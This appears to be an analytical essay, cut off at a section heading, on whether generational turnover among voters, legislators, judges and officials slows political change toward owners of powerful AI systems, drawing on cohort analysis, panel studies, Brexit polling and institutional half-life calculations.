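# Generational turnover as a brake on political change in an AI transition

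## What generational turnover is and why it might slow a shift of power to AI owners

Generational turnover is the replacement of older members of a population or institution by younger ones. It happens in electorates as older voters die and young people reach voting age, and in courts, civil services, legislatures and parties through retirement, defeat and new appointments. Social scientists have studied it for about a century, largely because it often seems to change a group's politics even when individual members keep their views.

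Generational turnover matters here because AI may shift economic power faster than people leave office. If machines take over much of the work that people now do for pay, income and bargaining power could pass from workers to whoever owns the machines, and political institutions might then shift in the owners' favour. But the voters, judges, legislators and officials at the time would have grown up in an economy that ran on human labour, and many of them would stay for years. It seems reasonable to expect them to slow the political shift. How reliable that expectation is depends on how opinions change, how long people hold office, and whether officeholders still make the decisions.

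### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that 70-year-olds read a newspaper most mornings and 25-year-olds hardly ever do. The gap could be an age effect, meaning that people take up newspapers as they settle down, and today's 25-year-olds will have done the same by the time they are 70. It could also be a cohort effect, meaning that people who grew up with newspapers kept the habit, people who grew up with phones never acquired it, and neither group will change much. A period effect affects everyone alive at the time, as when a town's only newspaper closes. That would not explain a gap between old and young, but it would explain a drop between one survey and the next. *Cohorts* (2006), a chapter of the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, treats newspaper reading as a case where comparing periods is the wrong method, and contrasts it with the Great Depression, which had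 a permanent effect on people of all ages.

These effects are hard to separate in survey data because a person's age is the current year minus the birth year. Nobody can compare people of different ages while holding both years constant. Fosse and Winship (2023) note that most of the methodological literature is about techniques for isolating each effect. The demographer Norman Ryder's encyclopedia article *Cohort Analysis* instead recommends following each cohort from entry to exit and then comparing the cohorts.

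Ryder defines a cohort as a set of people who went through the same event in the same period. The event is usually birth, but it can be entry into any group. *Cohort Change*, another encyclopedia article, gives the example of a new intake of employees. An officeholder therefore belongs to one cohort by birth and another by entry into office. Someone born in 1970 who becomes a judge in 2030 grew up at the same time as other people born around 1970 and shares a route into office with the other people who become judges in 2030. Ryder wanted to reserve the word "generation" for parents and children, but people commonly use it for birth cohorts too, and "generational turnover" follows that usage.

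### Replacement and conversion

The average view in a group can change through cohort replacement, in which older members leave and newer ones with different views join, or through conversion, in which existing members change their minds. Suppose 60 members of a 100-member council oppose a measure and 40 support it. The council becomes evenly split if ten opponents retire and ten supporters replace them, or if ten opponents change their minds. But conversion could happen in a week and be reversed just as quickly.

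A group's average view is the sum of *w* × *m* over all its cohorts, where *w* is a cohort's share of the group and *m* is the average view within that cohort. Replacement changes the shares, while conversion changes the averages within cohorts. The yearly effect of replacement is roughly the fraction of members who leave multiplied by the gap in views between those who leave and those who arrive, so turnover has no effect on the average if there is no gap. Suppose 2 percent of an electorate turns over each year, and the newcomers are 20 percentage points more favourable to a policy than the people they replace. Support then rises by 0.4 points a year, or about 4 points in a decade. If 2 percent of the electorate instead switched from opposing the policy to supporting it, support would rise by 2 points in a single year.

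Age effects can change individuals' views without changing the population's average, as long as the mix of ages stays the same. If everyone grows more cautious between thirty and sixty, for example, each newly cautious cohort replaces the one before it. Unless the age mix changes, a lasting shift in the average requires either a period effect, which changes people's minds, or a cohort effect, which occurs as younger generations replace older ones.

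### Where the idea comes from

In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), the first comprehensive treatment of the subject, the sociologist Karl Mannheim asked what social life would be like if one generation lived forever and none followed it. Such people would still encounter new circumstances, but they would fit each new experience into a framework set by earlier ones. They would also have to learn to forget, which real societies do through death and birth. Newcomers have what Mannheim called "fresh contact" with the culture they inherit. They approach it differently, without the weight of earlier experience, and select different things from it.

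Mannheim insisted that fresh contact has no built-in political direction. He thought nothing was more false than the assumption that the young are progressive and the old conservative, and noted that the German student associations of his day were less progressive than many old liberals. Similarly, a cohort that grows up among very rich AI companies might be friendlier to them than its parents were, or much more hostile.

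Ryder brought the idea into demography in 1965 with *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (reprinted 1985), which Fosse and Winship describe as the most cited work on the topic. He called the process by which a society persists although every member dies "demographic metabolism". He argued that the new cohort arriving each year both threatens a society's stability and gives it a chance to change. He thought this made up for how little individual adults change, and wrote that a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond" (quoted in Striessnig and Lutz's 2016 *Demographic Metabolism at Work*). Like Mannheim, he did not equate change with improvement.

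Ryder's *Cohort Analysis* suggests that adults are hard to change because they come to depend on the rewards of their roles. As they take on spouses, children and a position in some hierarchy, each commitment gives them more to lose by deviating. Ryder thought economies adapt to this by relying more on recruiting new cohorts than on retraining old ones when technology changes. But he cautioned that theorists can't rule out change in adults, because people pass through several organisations in their lives, and each trains its entrants afresh. Striessnig and Lutz go further, arguing that how long a cohort keeps a trait depends on the trait. In their view, a person's highest level of schooling hardly changes after a certain age, but researchers have to measure how stable an attitude is.

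Psychologists have competing hypotheses about how people's openness to attitude change varies with age. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), tested two of them on American election surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly between the 1950s and 1980. The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people are highly open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but that this openness drops steeply straight afterwards and stays low for life. The increasing-persistence hypothesis holds that people grow gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. A third hypothesis, lifelong openness, holds that people remain about equally ready to change at every age. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) says Krosnick and Alwin's results give reasonable support to the impressionable-years hypothesis.

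Which of these hypotheses is right matters a great deal for institutions. If the impressionable years are decisive, a parliament of forty-year-olds is about as hard to persuade as one of seventy-year-olds. Under increasing persistence, members become harder to persuade as they age, so a court full of people in their seventies is the hardest to change. Under lifelong openness, any institution can change course without replacing its members. The usual picture of adult stability allows for temporary shifts. It holds that people have settled dispositions, which are views they form by early adulthood and later return to, so a scandal or a recession may change a voter's views for a year or two but not permanently.

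### AI owners and their share of economic power

AI owners are the people and firms that own or control the most capable AI systems and the computing power they run on. The term includes companies that train such systems, the shareholders who control them and the owners of the data centres, but not people who subscribe to a chatbot.

AI owners' share of economic power could grow if they captured income that people now earn by working. Labour has received about 60 percent of US gross domestic product for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz,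 think AI could break this pattern by competing with people at nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a skilled employee takes years to train. Firms that kept human staff would then lose business to firms that used AI instead, and money once paid as wages would go to whoever supplies the AI.

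The gains from AI may not stay with its owners. Competition among suppliers could push prices down and pass much of the gain to customers, and owners of land or energy could take a large cut. Governments could tax the proceeds and redistribute them, or citizens could own shares. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which much power passes to the AI systems themselves rather than to a small group of humans. The AI owners' share would therefore grow only if AI replaces paid work on a large scale and the returns stay with the owners.

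If both happened, politics would come under pressure too. States today need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and need most of them to obey the law without constant coercion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens, and that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Generational turnover might limit how fast institutions yield to these pressures.

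### Delay and limit

Someone who says that turnover protects a society against concentrated power may mean one of two quite different things.

One claim is that holdovers delay a shift in power. A holdover is someone still in office whose outlook formed, and who was selected, under the earlier economic order. When a new order arises, holdovers still have votes and seats, so it cannot fully take hold until they leave. The other claim is that no ruler, party or class of owners stays in place forever, because its members die and their successors look at things afresh.

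Mannheim retells two older thought experiments that show how the delay depends on generations overlapping and on how long people live. David Hume imagined human beings succeeding one another like butterflies, with one whole generation vanishing as the next appeared. Each generation could then choose its own form of government without reference to its ancestors. Hume thought real generations have to preserve some continuity because they overlap. Auguste Comte imagined changing the length of life. He thought longer lives would slow progress because the old would restrain it for longer, and shorter lives would speed it up, at some risk of shallowness.

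Long tenure thus lengthens the delay before a new order takes hold, but weakens the limit that death places on entrenched power. A judge who sits for forty years holds back a new order for a long time if the old one appointed her, but entrenches the new order for just as long if it appointed her. The case for turnover as a brake rests on the delay. The limit is a separate matter, which AI would affect by a different route.

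### The turnover argument

Ryder's view of social change, set beside Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy, yields an argument with five premises.

1. Adults rarely change settled political views, so an electorate, court, legislature or civil service changes its outlook mainly as members leave and others join.
2. Replacement is slow compared with the AI transition.
3. Nobody can hasten or stop replacement at will.
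4. The people in place would use their positions to protect citizens.
5. Those people make the decisions, and their staff and suppliers do not.

Conclusion: political institutions will shift toward AI owners no faster than generations change.

A shift toward AI owners means that laws, rulings and official practice increasingly favour them where their interests conflict with those of other citizens. The conclusion is that generational turnover limits how fast this shift can happen. The shift may not happen at all, and younger cohorts could move institutions the other way. The limit also may not last, because the people already in office eventually leave.

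The first premise extends the impressionable-years idea from individuals to institutions. It can still hold if some members change their views, as long as they are few or drift back. If such changes were common, an institution could shift toward AI owners within a single term without any change in membership.

Premise 2 depends on how slow turnover is relative to economic change, so slow turnover alone does not establish it. If AI took sixty years to displace most paid work, nearly every office would have changed hands by then, and few holdovers would remain to slow the shift of power. The brake matters most when the economy changes within a typical officeholder's career.

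The third premise rules out both forced turnover and a halt to turnover. Forced turnover means replacing officeholders before they would have left, or adding enough new ones to outvote them. For example, a government that enlarges a court and fills the new seats with allies doesn't have to wait for the sitting judges to retire. Turnover would halt if officeholders could keep their seats indefinitely, and the succession of generations would then no longer set the pace of political change.

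Slow change helps citizens only if the people who stay are on their side, as premise 4 assumes. This requires more than stable opinions. A legislator may hold the same convictions for thirty years, but they may favour AI owners or have no bearing on the questions AI raises. She may also care about citizens but do nothing because she would lose her seat if she acted.

Premise 5 connects what officeholders believe with what their institutions do. Officials have always relied on others to research, draft, advise and handle cases. AI staff are AI systems that do this work in place of an officeholder's human staff, and suppliers can replace these systems far more often than voters replace a legislator. A minister could keep her post and her principles for a decade while the systems that draft her bills and summarise her options change every few months, on the supplier's schedule.

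## Do electorates change because voters change their minds or because voters are replaced?

Premise 1 of the turnover argument is that adults rarely change settled political views, so a group's outlook changes mainly as some people leave and others join. Researchers can test this by interviewing the same voters several times to see whether changes of mind last, or by working out how much of a known shift in public opinion came from older voters dying and younger ones joining the electorate. Researchers using both methods have found a large role for replacement, but the evidence supports the premise much more strongly on some issues than on others.

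### Do changes of mind last?

A woman who tells a survey interviewer that she supports a policy in 2010 and opposes it in 2012 may have changed her mind, but she may also have misread the question or been reacting to that week's news. A third interview in 2014 helps distinguish these explanations. If she changed her mind, her 2014 answer should match her 2012 answer. If her underlying view stayed the same, one of her first two answers was a temporary departure from it, and her 2014 answer is equally likely to match either.

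Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which between 2006 and 2014 included three panels of people who gave three interviews each, about two years apart. For each question, they predicted the third answer from the first two:

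predicted third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

The weight *φ* (phi) is the share of the prediction that rests on the more recent answer. When *φ* is near 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, as expected if people fluctuate around a settled disposition. When *φ* is near 1, the first answer adds nothing to the second, which means that people who changed their answer between the first two interviews kept the new one. Kiley and Vaisey call this active updating. The term *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how predictable the third answer is. It is close to zero for questions that people answer more or less at random.

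One of the questions was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they all had settled dispositions, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The evidence of lasting change is therefore the extra 18 or so people, less than 1 percent of the sample. Yet *φ* for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions in the study.

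Kiley and Vaisey ran the test on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. They found no evidence of active updating on 75 of them, and most values of *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6. On most questions, less than 1 percent of people seemed to make a lasting change over two years, and the share was never above 5 percent.

None of the hypotheses about age that Krosnick and Alwin had tested fits all the results. Whether people saw themselves as liberal or conservative showed evidence of updating only up to age 30, which fits the impressionable-years hypothesis. On government spending on health care, people over 30 still updated their views, but less than younger people did, which is closer to the increasing-persistence hypothesis. Just under half of the 183 questions showed some updating but no consistent difference by age. On a few, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children,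 older people changed more than younger ones, perhaps because the young had not yet had to think about it.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same 183 questions with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed the three panels separately, and for each of the 536 combinations of question and panel they compared the best model that allowed active updating with the best model that did not. The settled-dispositions model did better in 71 percent of cases and the active-updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were too close to call. The test set a low bar for active updating, because lasting changes by a small number of people could be enough for that model to do better.

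For 69 of the questions asked in all three panels, the results favoured settled dispositions in every panel. They consistently favoured active updating for only three: whether people read a newspaper, whether they had a gun at home, and how often they went to a bar. Vaisey and Kiley find the gun result reassuring because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so the method can evidently detect lasting change.

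### What the panel tests can miss

Each panel covers only about four years, and the average answer to most questions changed very little in that time. Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no updating and no shift in the average answer fitted 83 percent of their cases acceptably. Most of the evidence that people keep their views therefore comes from issues on which public opinion was barely moving. They accept that settled views can change permanently when circumstances change, but they think this is rare and happens mainly around major public events. If AI displaced a large share of paid work, that would presumably be such an event.

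The tests are also poor at detecting a change that affects everyone equally. Kiley and Vaisey point out that in the 2020 version, the constant *α* absorbs any shift that moves all the answers in the same direction. If every voter became somewhat friendlier to AI companies between two interviews and stayed that way, *φ* would not reflect the change. Measurement error also pulls *φ* toward 0.5, because a careless answer looks the same as a temporary change of mind. There may therefore have been lasting changes of mind on some of the questions where opinion seems settled.

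Even the low rates of lasting change may matter. Suppose 1 percent of voters switched sides permanently every two years, all in the same direction. Support for a policy would move by 0.5 points a year, slightly faster than the 0.4 points a year from replacement in the earlier example of an electorate with 2 percent yearly turnover. In quiet times, changes of mind probably run in both directions and mostly cancel out, whereas replacement doesn't cancel out while the gap between old and young persists. But the relative importance of changes of mind and replacement could shift quickly if something pushed most of the people who change their minds in the same direction.

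Longer panel studies show more change among adults. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, analyzed 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like from six long-running panel studies in five countries. He found strong support for the view that people change persistently as they move through life, partly depending on what has happened to them before. These lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 questions from seven surveys, similarly finds that change within individuals is common but generally small. Such change is less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree.

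Both results compare change over time with differences between people, which is a demanding standard. Voters may range from fervent supporters of a policy to fervent opponents, so a modest shift in one direction would look small by comparison. But it could still turn a minority into a majority if many voters were near the middle.

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, raise the more basic problem that the data may not be able to reveal settled dispositions at all. They use the example of an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. Chance in the early draws determines whether the urn fills mostly with red or mostly with black, and the proportion gradually settles. In a second process, each urn starts with a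 randomly chosen proportion that the draws never alter. The two processes generate every possible sequence of colours with the same probability, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that the same is true of attitudes. In their alternative model, everyone starts out alike, and each new answer depends on the average of all the person's previous answers, plus a random element that shrinks slightly as answers accumulate. This produces the same data as a model in which people have fixed dispositions from the start. Older people would be hard to move under either model, since a long history outweighs one new experience. But each experience has a lasting effect in the alternative model, whereas its effect fades if dispositions are fixed. The two models could therefore fit every existing panel equally well and still predict different effects of ten years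 of economic upheaval on voters' opinions.

### Splitting a shift in opinion into two parts

The second way to test the premise doesn't require interviewing anyone twice. Between two surveys, both the cohorts' shares of the electorate (*w*) and their average views (*m*) may change. A decomposition splits the resulting change in the overall average into two effects:

composition effect = sum over cohorts of (*w*₂ − *w*₁) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2

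rate effect = sum over cohorts of (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2

The composition effect measures cohort replacement. It is the change that would occur if the cohorts' shares changed but each cohort's views stayed at the midpoint between their starting and ending values. The rate effect measures conversion, plus any random noise in the surveys. It is the change that would occur if the views changed but the shares stayed at their midpoint. The two effects add up exactly to the total change.

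Suppose older voters make up half of an electorate and 60 percent of them support a policy, compared with 30 percent of younger voters. Overall support is 45 percent. Some years later, older voters make up 40 percent of the electorate, and support has fallen to 56 percent among older voters and 26 percent among younger voters. Overall support has fallen 7 points, to 38 percent. The composition effect is −0.1 × 58 + 0.1 × 28, or −3 points. The rate effect is −4 × 0.45 − 4 × 0.55, or −4 points.

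A decomposition measures only net conversion. If a million people in a cohort switch from one side to the other and a million switch back, the cohort's average does not change and the rate effect is zero. The method also cannot show whether the people who converted will stay converted.

### Brexit

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted by 52 to 48 percent to leave the European Union, and opinion has since turned against the decision. In August 2016 the polling company YouGov found that 46 percent of respondents thought the decision was right and 42 percent thought it was wrong. By August 2023, 32 percent thought it was right and 56 percent thought it was wrong.

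Brexit is a good case for replacement because age divided voters sharply. YouGov asked representative samples of the electorate whether Brexit was right, collecting 6,664 valid responses across the autumns of 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022. In 2016 the share calling Brexit right was more than 40 percentage points higher in the oldest birth cohort than in the youngest. By 2022 the gap was more than 50 points, because the oldest cohorts had kept their support while the youngest had become more critical.

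A decomposition of these four surveys attributes 4.1 points, or 38 percent, of the fall in support to replacement, along with 2.7 points, or 32 percent, of the rise in opposition. Changes within cohorts account for the rest. So even with an exceptionally wide gap between old and young, conversion contributed nearly twice as much as replacement to the change over the six years.

But the contribution from replacement grew in a nearly straight line, while changes within cohorts were uneven and sometimes reversed for a couple of years. Turnover also contributed steadily to the change in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988, while the contribution from individual change was erratic. This regularity makes replacement easier to project. If every British cohort kept its average views from 2016 to 2022, replacement alone would reduce the share calling Brexit right from about 40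 percent to about 33 percent by 2030.

In *The UK and closer ties with the EU* (2025), the political analyst Peter Kellner made a rougher estimate by counting votes. Leave won by 1.3 million votes in 2016. Kellner estimates that 3.2 million Leave voters and 1.8 million Remain voters have since died, which leaves the survivors almost evenly split. He then adds three million new voters, who he assumes favour rejoining by five to one. Together, the deaths and new voters turn the Leave majority into a pro-EU majority of 2.1 million. Finally, he allows for people who have changed their minds, including 4.1 million Leave voters who now want to rejoin and 1.1 million Remain voters who would stay out, which raises the pro-EU majority to 8.1 million.

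On these figures, the margin has swung by 9.4 million votes, and replacement accounts for 3.4 million of them, or 36 percent. That is close to the decomposition's results, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations rely on YouGov data and they cover different years and slightly different questions. Kellner's total also depends on his assumptions about turnout, especially that only half of the six million people who have reached voting age would vote.

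Kellner's article also shows why it matters whether conversions last. He thinks the Leave voters who have switched sides might return to their old view if the government sought much closer trading links with the EU, for example by rejoining the customs union and single market. If all of them did, the electorate would be evenly divided again. Replacement is harder to reverse because the Leave voters who have died are no longer in the electorate. But the switch was more than a passing mood, since few Leave voters called Brexit a mistake until it had fully taken effect, and the share who did then rose steadily as its drawbacks became clearer.

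### Same-sex relationships

Conversion is even more visible in American attitudes to same-sex relationships. Downey reports in *Sexual morality* that opposition was high and mostly stable from 1972 to 1990, then fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years. It has risen slightly since 2020. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a nationally representative panel from 2008 to 2016 and argued that support grew too quickly for replacement to be the only explanation.

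Decompositions of the change in American attitudes toward same-sex relationships agree that people changing their views contributed more than cohort replacement. Jeannet and Drazanova (2023) cite an earlier analysis that attributed about two-thirds of the change to people changing their views and one-third to cohorts. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) divided General Social Survey data from 1973 to 2018 into three periods. Between 2002 and 2018, when states and then the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, both replacement and individual change made a significant difference, but individual change made the larger one.

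The panel test supports the same conclusion. Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of active updating on all six of the gay rights questions they tested. They think this happened because the issue was constantly in public view while party leaders, most prominently President Obama and other Democrats, were changing their positions. American opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way in recent years, but they found little updating there and concluded that replacement accounted for most of the change. A large shift in opinion therefore does not by itself show that people changed their minds.

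Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several reasons why so many adults reconsidered. Earlier debate had centred on religion and morality, but campaigners and the media came to present the issue as one of civil rights, so people could support equal treatment without giving up their religious beliefs. More people also knew friends, relatives or colleagues who were openly gay, and legalisation itself may have signalled a new norm. Their analysis doesn't separate these causes. But if the reframing mattered, voters may be able to change their position on an issue while keeping a settled disposition, because they no longer think the disposition applies to that issue.

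### Topics that people avoid discussing

The same issue looks different in a comparison of countries. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) analyzed 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question, they compared a model that predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone with one that also lets each cohort's average change linearly over time. Their measure, *τ* (tau), is the variance explained by the simpler model divided by the variance explained by the fuller one. When *τ* is near 1, allowing cohorts to change explains almost no additional variance.

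By this measure, views on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed mostly through differences between cohorts. This seems to contradict the decompositions because the two methods measure different things. A decomposition measures how much each process moved the average, while a wide and lasting gap between cohorts raises *τ* by helping to predict individual answers, even if every cohort is also changing. The American *τ* for this question was about 0.67. In Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's simulated examples, *τ* is 0.98 when only replacement is at work and 0.72 when cohorts differ and also change. The American result looks much more like the mixed case, and Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey say that changes within cohorts played a considerable part.

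The study's main finding is that replacement accounts for more of the change in opinion on topics that people rate as harder to discuss. The researchers asked 802 people in the eight countries how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide came near the top in most countries. Opinion on the harder topics did not change more or less overall. The effect on replacement was consistent across countries and fairly small, with *τ* rising by about 0.15 for each standard deviation of difficulty.

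Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two explanations but can't decide between them. People may hold such views too deeply to reconsider them, or they may talk about them so little that they never learn others have changed their minds. Cohorts did change on some questions, mostly about bringing up children and confidence in institutions. For example, confidence in the courts changed in Argentina around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship, and confidence in the armed forces changed in Japan as the government restructured them.

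### What kind of issue are the claims of AI owners?

Replacement seems to set the pace of change on matters where people form their views early and have little reason to revisit them, such as moral questions they avoid discussing and broad political identity. For replacement to have this effect, old and young must also differ widely, as they did over Brexit. Conversion matters more when an issue is constantly in the news, when party leaders change sides, or when the thing people are judging has changed.

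AI owners might want low taxes on their profits, permission to build data centres, contracts to run public services and limits on their liability for harm. Few voters can have formed views on these issues in early adulthood, because most of them did not exist then. The issues are also practical ones about money, jobs and public services, which are probably easier to discuss than abortion or suicide. If AI displaced much paid work, the issue would almost certainly be in the news.

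The closest comparisons in the panel data suggest that voters change their minds. Kiley and Vaisey found the most evidence of lasting change on three questions: confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, confidence in banks, and whether people thought they could find a good job. The panels ran through a financial crisis and a change of president. For confidence in the executive, *φ* was 0.95 in the panel that spanned the change of president and 0.57 in the panel wholly within Obama's presidency. People's confidence in most of the other institutions was settled. Voters may therefore keep a stable view of AI companies until something happens to the companies or to the voters' own prospects, and then revise it quickly.

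Broader dispositions could still slow them down. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak evidence that people update their views on whether the government should reduce inequality or do more in general. A voter who has believed in redistribution since her twenties will probably keep believing in it, but she may still oppose a particular tax on computing power, especially if its opponents persuade her that her town would lose a data centre. She may also change parties while keeping her outlook, since party identification was among the political questions that people of every age updated most.

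Premise 1 is fairly safe as a claim about voters' general political outlook over a few ordinary years. It is much weaker as a claim about their views on the specific demands of AI owners during an economic upheaval, even without AI systems trying to persuade them. This doesn't make voters likely to side with the owners. Leave voters turned against Brexit as its drawbacks became clearer, and people who lost work to AI might turn against the companies that supplied it. But an electorate could move a long way in either direction between one election and the next, well before a generation of voters is replaced.

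## How long it takes to replace voters, legislators, judges, officials and party leaders

Premise 2 of the turnover argument is that replacement is slow compared with the AI transition. Whether this is true depends on who is being replaced, because half of a legislature can change within a few years, while replacing half of an electorate takes decades. It also depends on how evenly an institution is divided, since one new member can change its course.

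### Jefferson's calculation

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind the next. He thought the earth belongs to the living, so a nation's laws and debts should lapse once most of the people who were adults when they were made have died. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later, the average remaining life of a 21-year-old in his mortality tables. That generation could bind itself for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at age 54.

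Adults alive at any one time are of all ages, so many have much less than 34 years left. Jefferson therefore used a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society where that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. He rounded this to 19 years and argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time.

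A modern version is possible with Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera's *United States Life Tables, 2024* (2026), the official American mortality tables. A life table of this kind starts with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies one year's death rates to them at every age. One column, *T*, gives the total number of years they live after each birthday. If 100,000 people were born every year and death rates never changed, *T* would also be the number of people alive above each age. In *t* years' time, the survivors among today's adults will all be at least 21 + *t* years old, so half will have died when

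*T*(21 + *t*) = *T*(21) / 2

It would take about 30 years for half of today's American adults aged 21 and over to die, compared with fewer than 19 in Jefferson's calculation. This estimate comes from the 2024 table, where *T*(21) is 5,812,874 and *T*(51) is 2,907,925, almost exactly half. Counting from the current voting age of 18, it would take about 31 years.

This is only a rough guide to the electorate. If death rates keep falling, replacement will take longer than the 2024 rates imply. But turnover is faster among actual voters, because older people are generally more likely to vote. Immigrants who become citizens also reduce the share of votes that today's adults hold.

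Jefferson argued that laws need an expiry date even if a new generation has the power to repeal them, because a majority can't always get its way. He blamed unequal representation, factions that take over public councils, and bribery that corrupts them. If he was right, laws can outlast the majorities that made them. Existing protections for workers might survive for some time after most of their supporters had died, but so might laws that favoured AI owners.

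### Replacement rates and half-lives

Most institutions don't have a life table, but a simpler calculation gives a reasonable estimate. If a fraction *r* of the members leaves each year, the share of the original members left after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*

The half-life of an office is the time until half of its present members have been replaced. If a fraction *r* of members is replaced each year, the half-life in years is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *r*). At 5 percent a year, 95 percent of the original members remain after one year, about 90 percent after two, and half after 13.5. In a body of constant size, *r* is roughly 1 divided by the average length of service in years.

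The formula is accurate only if the original members keep leaving at the same rate, but today's voters will die at a higher rate as they age. New 18-year-olds make up about 1.6 percent of the adults in the 2024 life table each year, so the formula gives a half-life of 42 years, while the true figure is 31. The half-life is about 69 percent of the average length of service if people leave at random, but only 50 percent if everyone serves for the same length of time and their starting dates are evenly spread, which is roughly true of an electorate.

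Legislatures turn over much faster. The US House elected in November 2026 has 102 new members out of 435, the largest new class since 1992 (Green and Hunter 2026, *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*). If every election replaced the same share of the remaining members, half of the original members would be gone in about five years. But 2026 was unusual, with many retirements, primary defeats and redrawn districts. If new classes were half as large, that would take about 11 years.

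In the 100-member Senate, Green and Hunter count 21 new members, including people returning after a gap, and expect the class to be the largest since 1946. CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in for the 120th Congress* (2026) has a slightly lower count. If classes of either size were typical, the Senate's half-life would be six or seven years, but this class is clearly unusual.

These rates may also hide a core of long-serving members. If the same closely fought seats keep changing hands, the House can have many newcomers at every election while members in safe seats stay for decades. Four of the party leaders and former leaders now leaving Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Mitch McConnell, arrived between 1981 and 1987. Even in safe seats, though, primary voters can turn against long-serving members. Axios' *Older Democrats walloped by midterms anti-establishment revolt*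 (2026) describes this happening to Democrats who had held their seats comfortably for decades, such as 78-year-old John Larson of Connecticut.

Judges with life tenure are among the slowest to replace. *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity* (Hilbink, 2024) puts the average term on the US Supreme Court since 1993 at 28 years, more than twice as long as in most comparable countries. The table below uses 26 years to avoid overstating the delay. It also uses illustrative averages of 25 years for career officials and six years for party leaders, but the true figures could differ widely between countries and parties.

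| Body | Replaced per year | Half-life | Original members left after 2 years | After 12 years | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electorate, aged 18 and over | 1.6% | 31 years | 97% | 81% | 62% |
| Court with life tenure (26-year average) | 3.8% | 18 years | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Career civil service (25-year average, illustrative) | 4.0% | 17 years | 92% | 61% | 38% |
| US House, at half the 2026 turnover | 6.0% | 11 years | 88% | 47% | 22% |
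| US House, at the 2026 turnover | 12.5% | 5 years | 77% | 20% | 4% |
| Party leaders (6-year average, illustrative) | 16.7% | 4 years | 69% | 11% | 1% |

The electorate's half-life and remaining shares come from the life table, and the other rows use the formula. The shares of judges and officials remaining after 24 years are probably too high, because people don't leave at random. If every official served exactly 25 years, only 4 percent of today's officials would be left after 24 years, instead of 38 percent.

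### The pivotal seat

An institution can change direction long before half of its members have left. The change often depends on the pivotal seat, the one that shifts the majority to the other side when it changes hands. According to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026), Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans in November 2026 and will have at least 54 senators, including allied independents. They must have started with 47, so the fourth gain gave them a majority. They won the House by gaining at least 33 seats, about 8 percent of the total.

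Gaining the pivotal seat on a court can take much longer. Suppose judges on a nine-member court serve for 26 years on average and leave at random, and a new political side fills every vacancy. If the new side starts with three seats, it needs two more for a majority. Each of the six opposing judges has a 1 in 26 chance of leaving in a given year, so the first departure takes an average of 26/6, or 4.3, years. Five opponents then remain, and the next departure takes an average of 26/5, or 5.2, years. The new side therefore needs about 9.5 years on average to gain a majority.

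A side that starts with no seats needs five departures:

26 × (1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5) ≈ 19 years

A side with four seats needs one more, which takes 5.2 years on average. The wait also depends heavily on luck. A side with three seats has about a 1 in 5 chance of gaining a majority within four years, and about an even chance within eight.

These estimates depend heavily on the new side filling every vacancy. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which side fills each one, including vacancies in seats the new side already holds. The new side would sometimes lose seats, and the average wait for a side with three seats would rise from 9.5 years to about 35. The coin toss is a crude model, because in practice a side controls appointments for several years at a time. But it shows that a new side needs to keep winning elections to take over a court through ordinary vacancies.

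### How often vacancies arise

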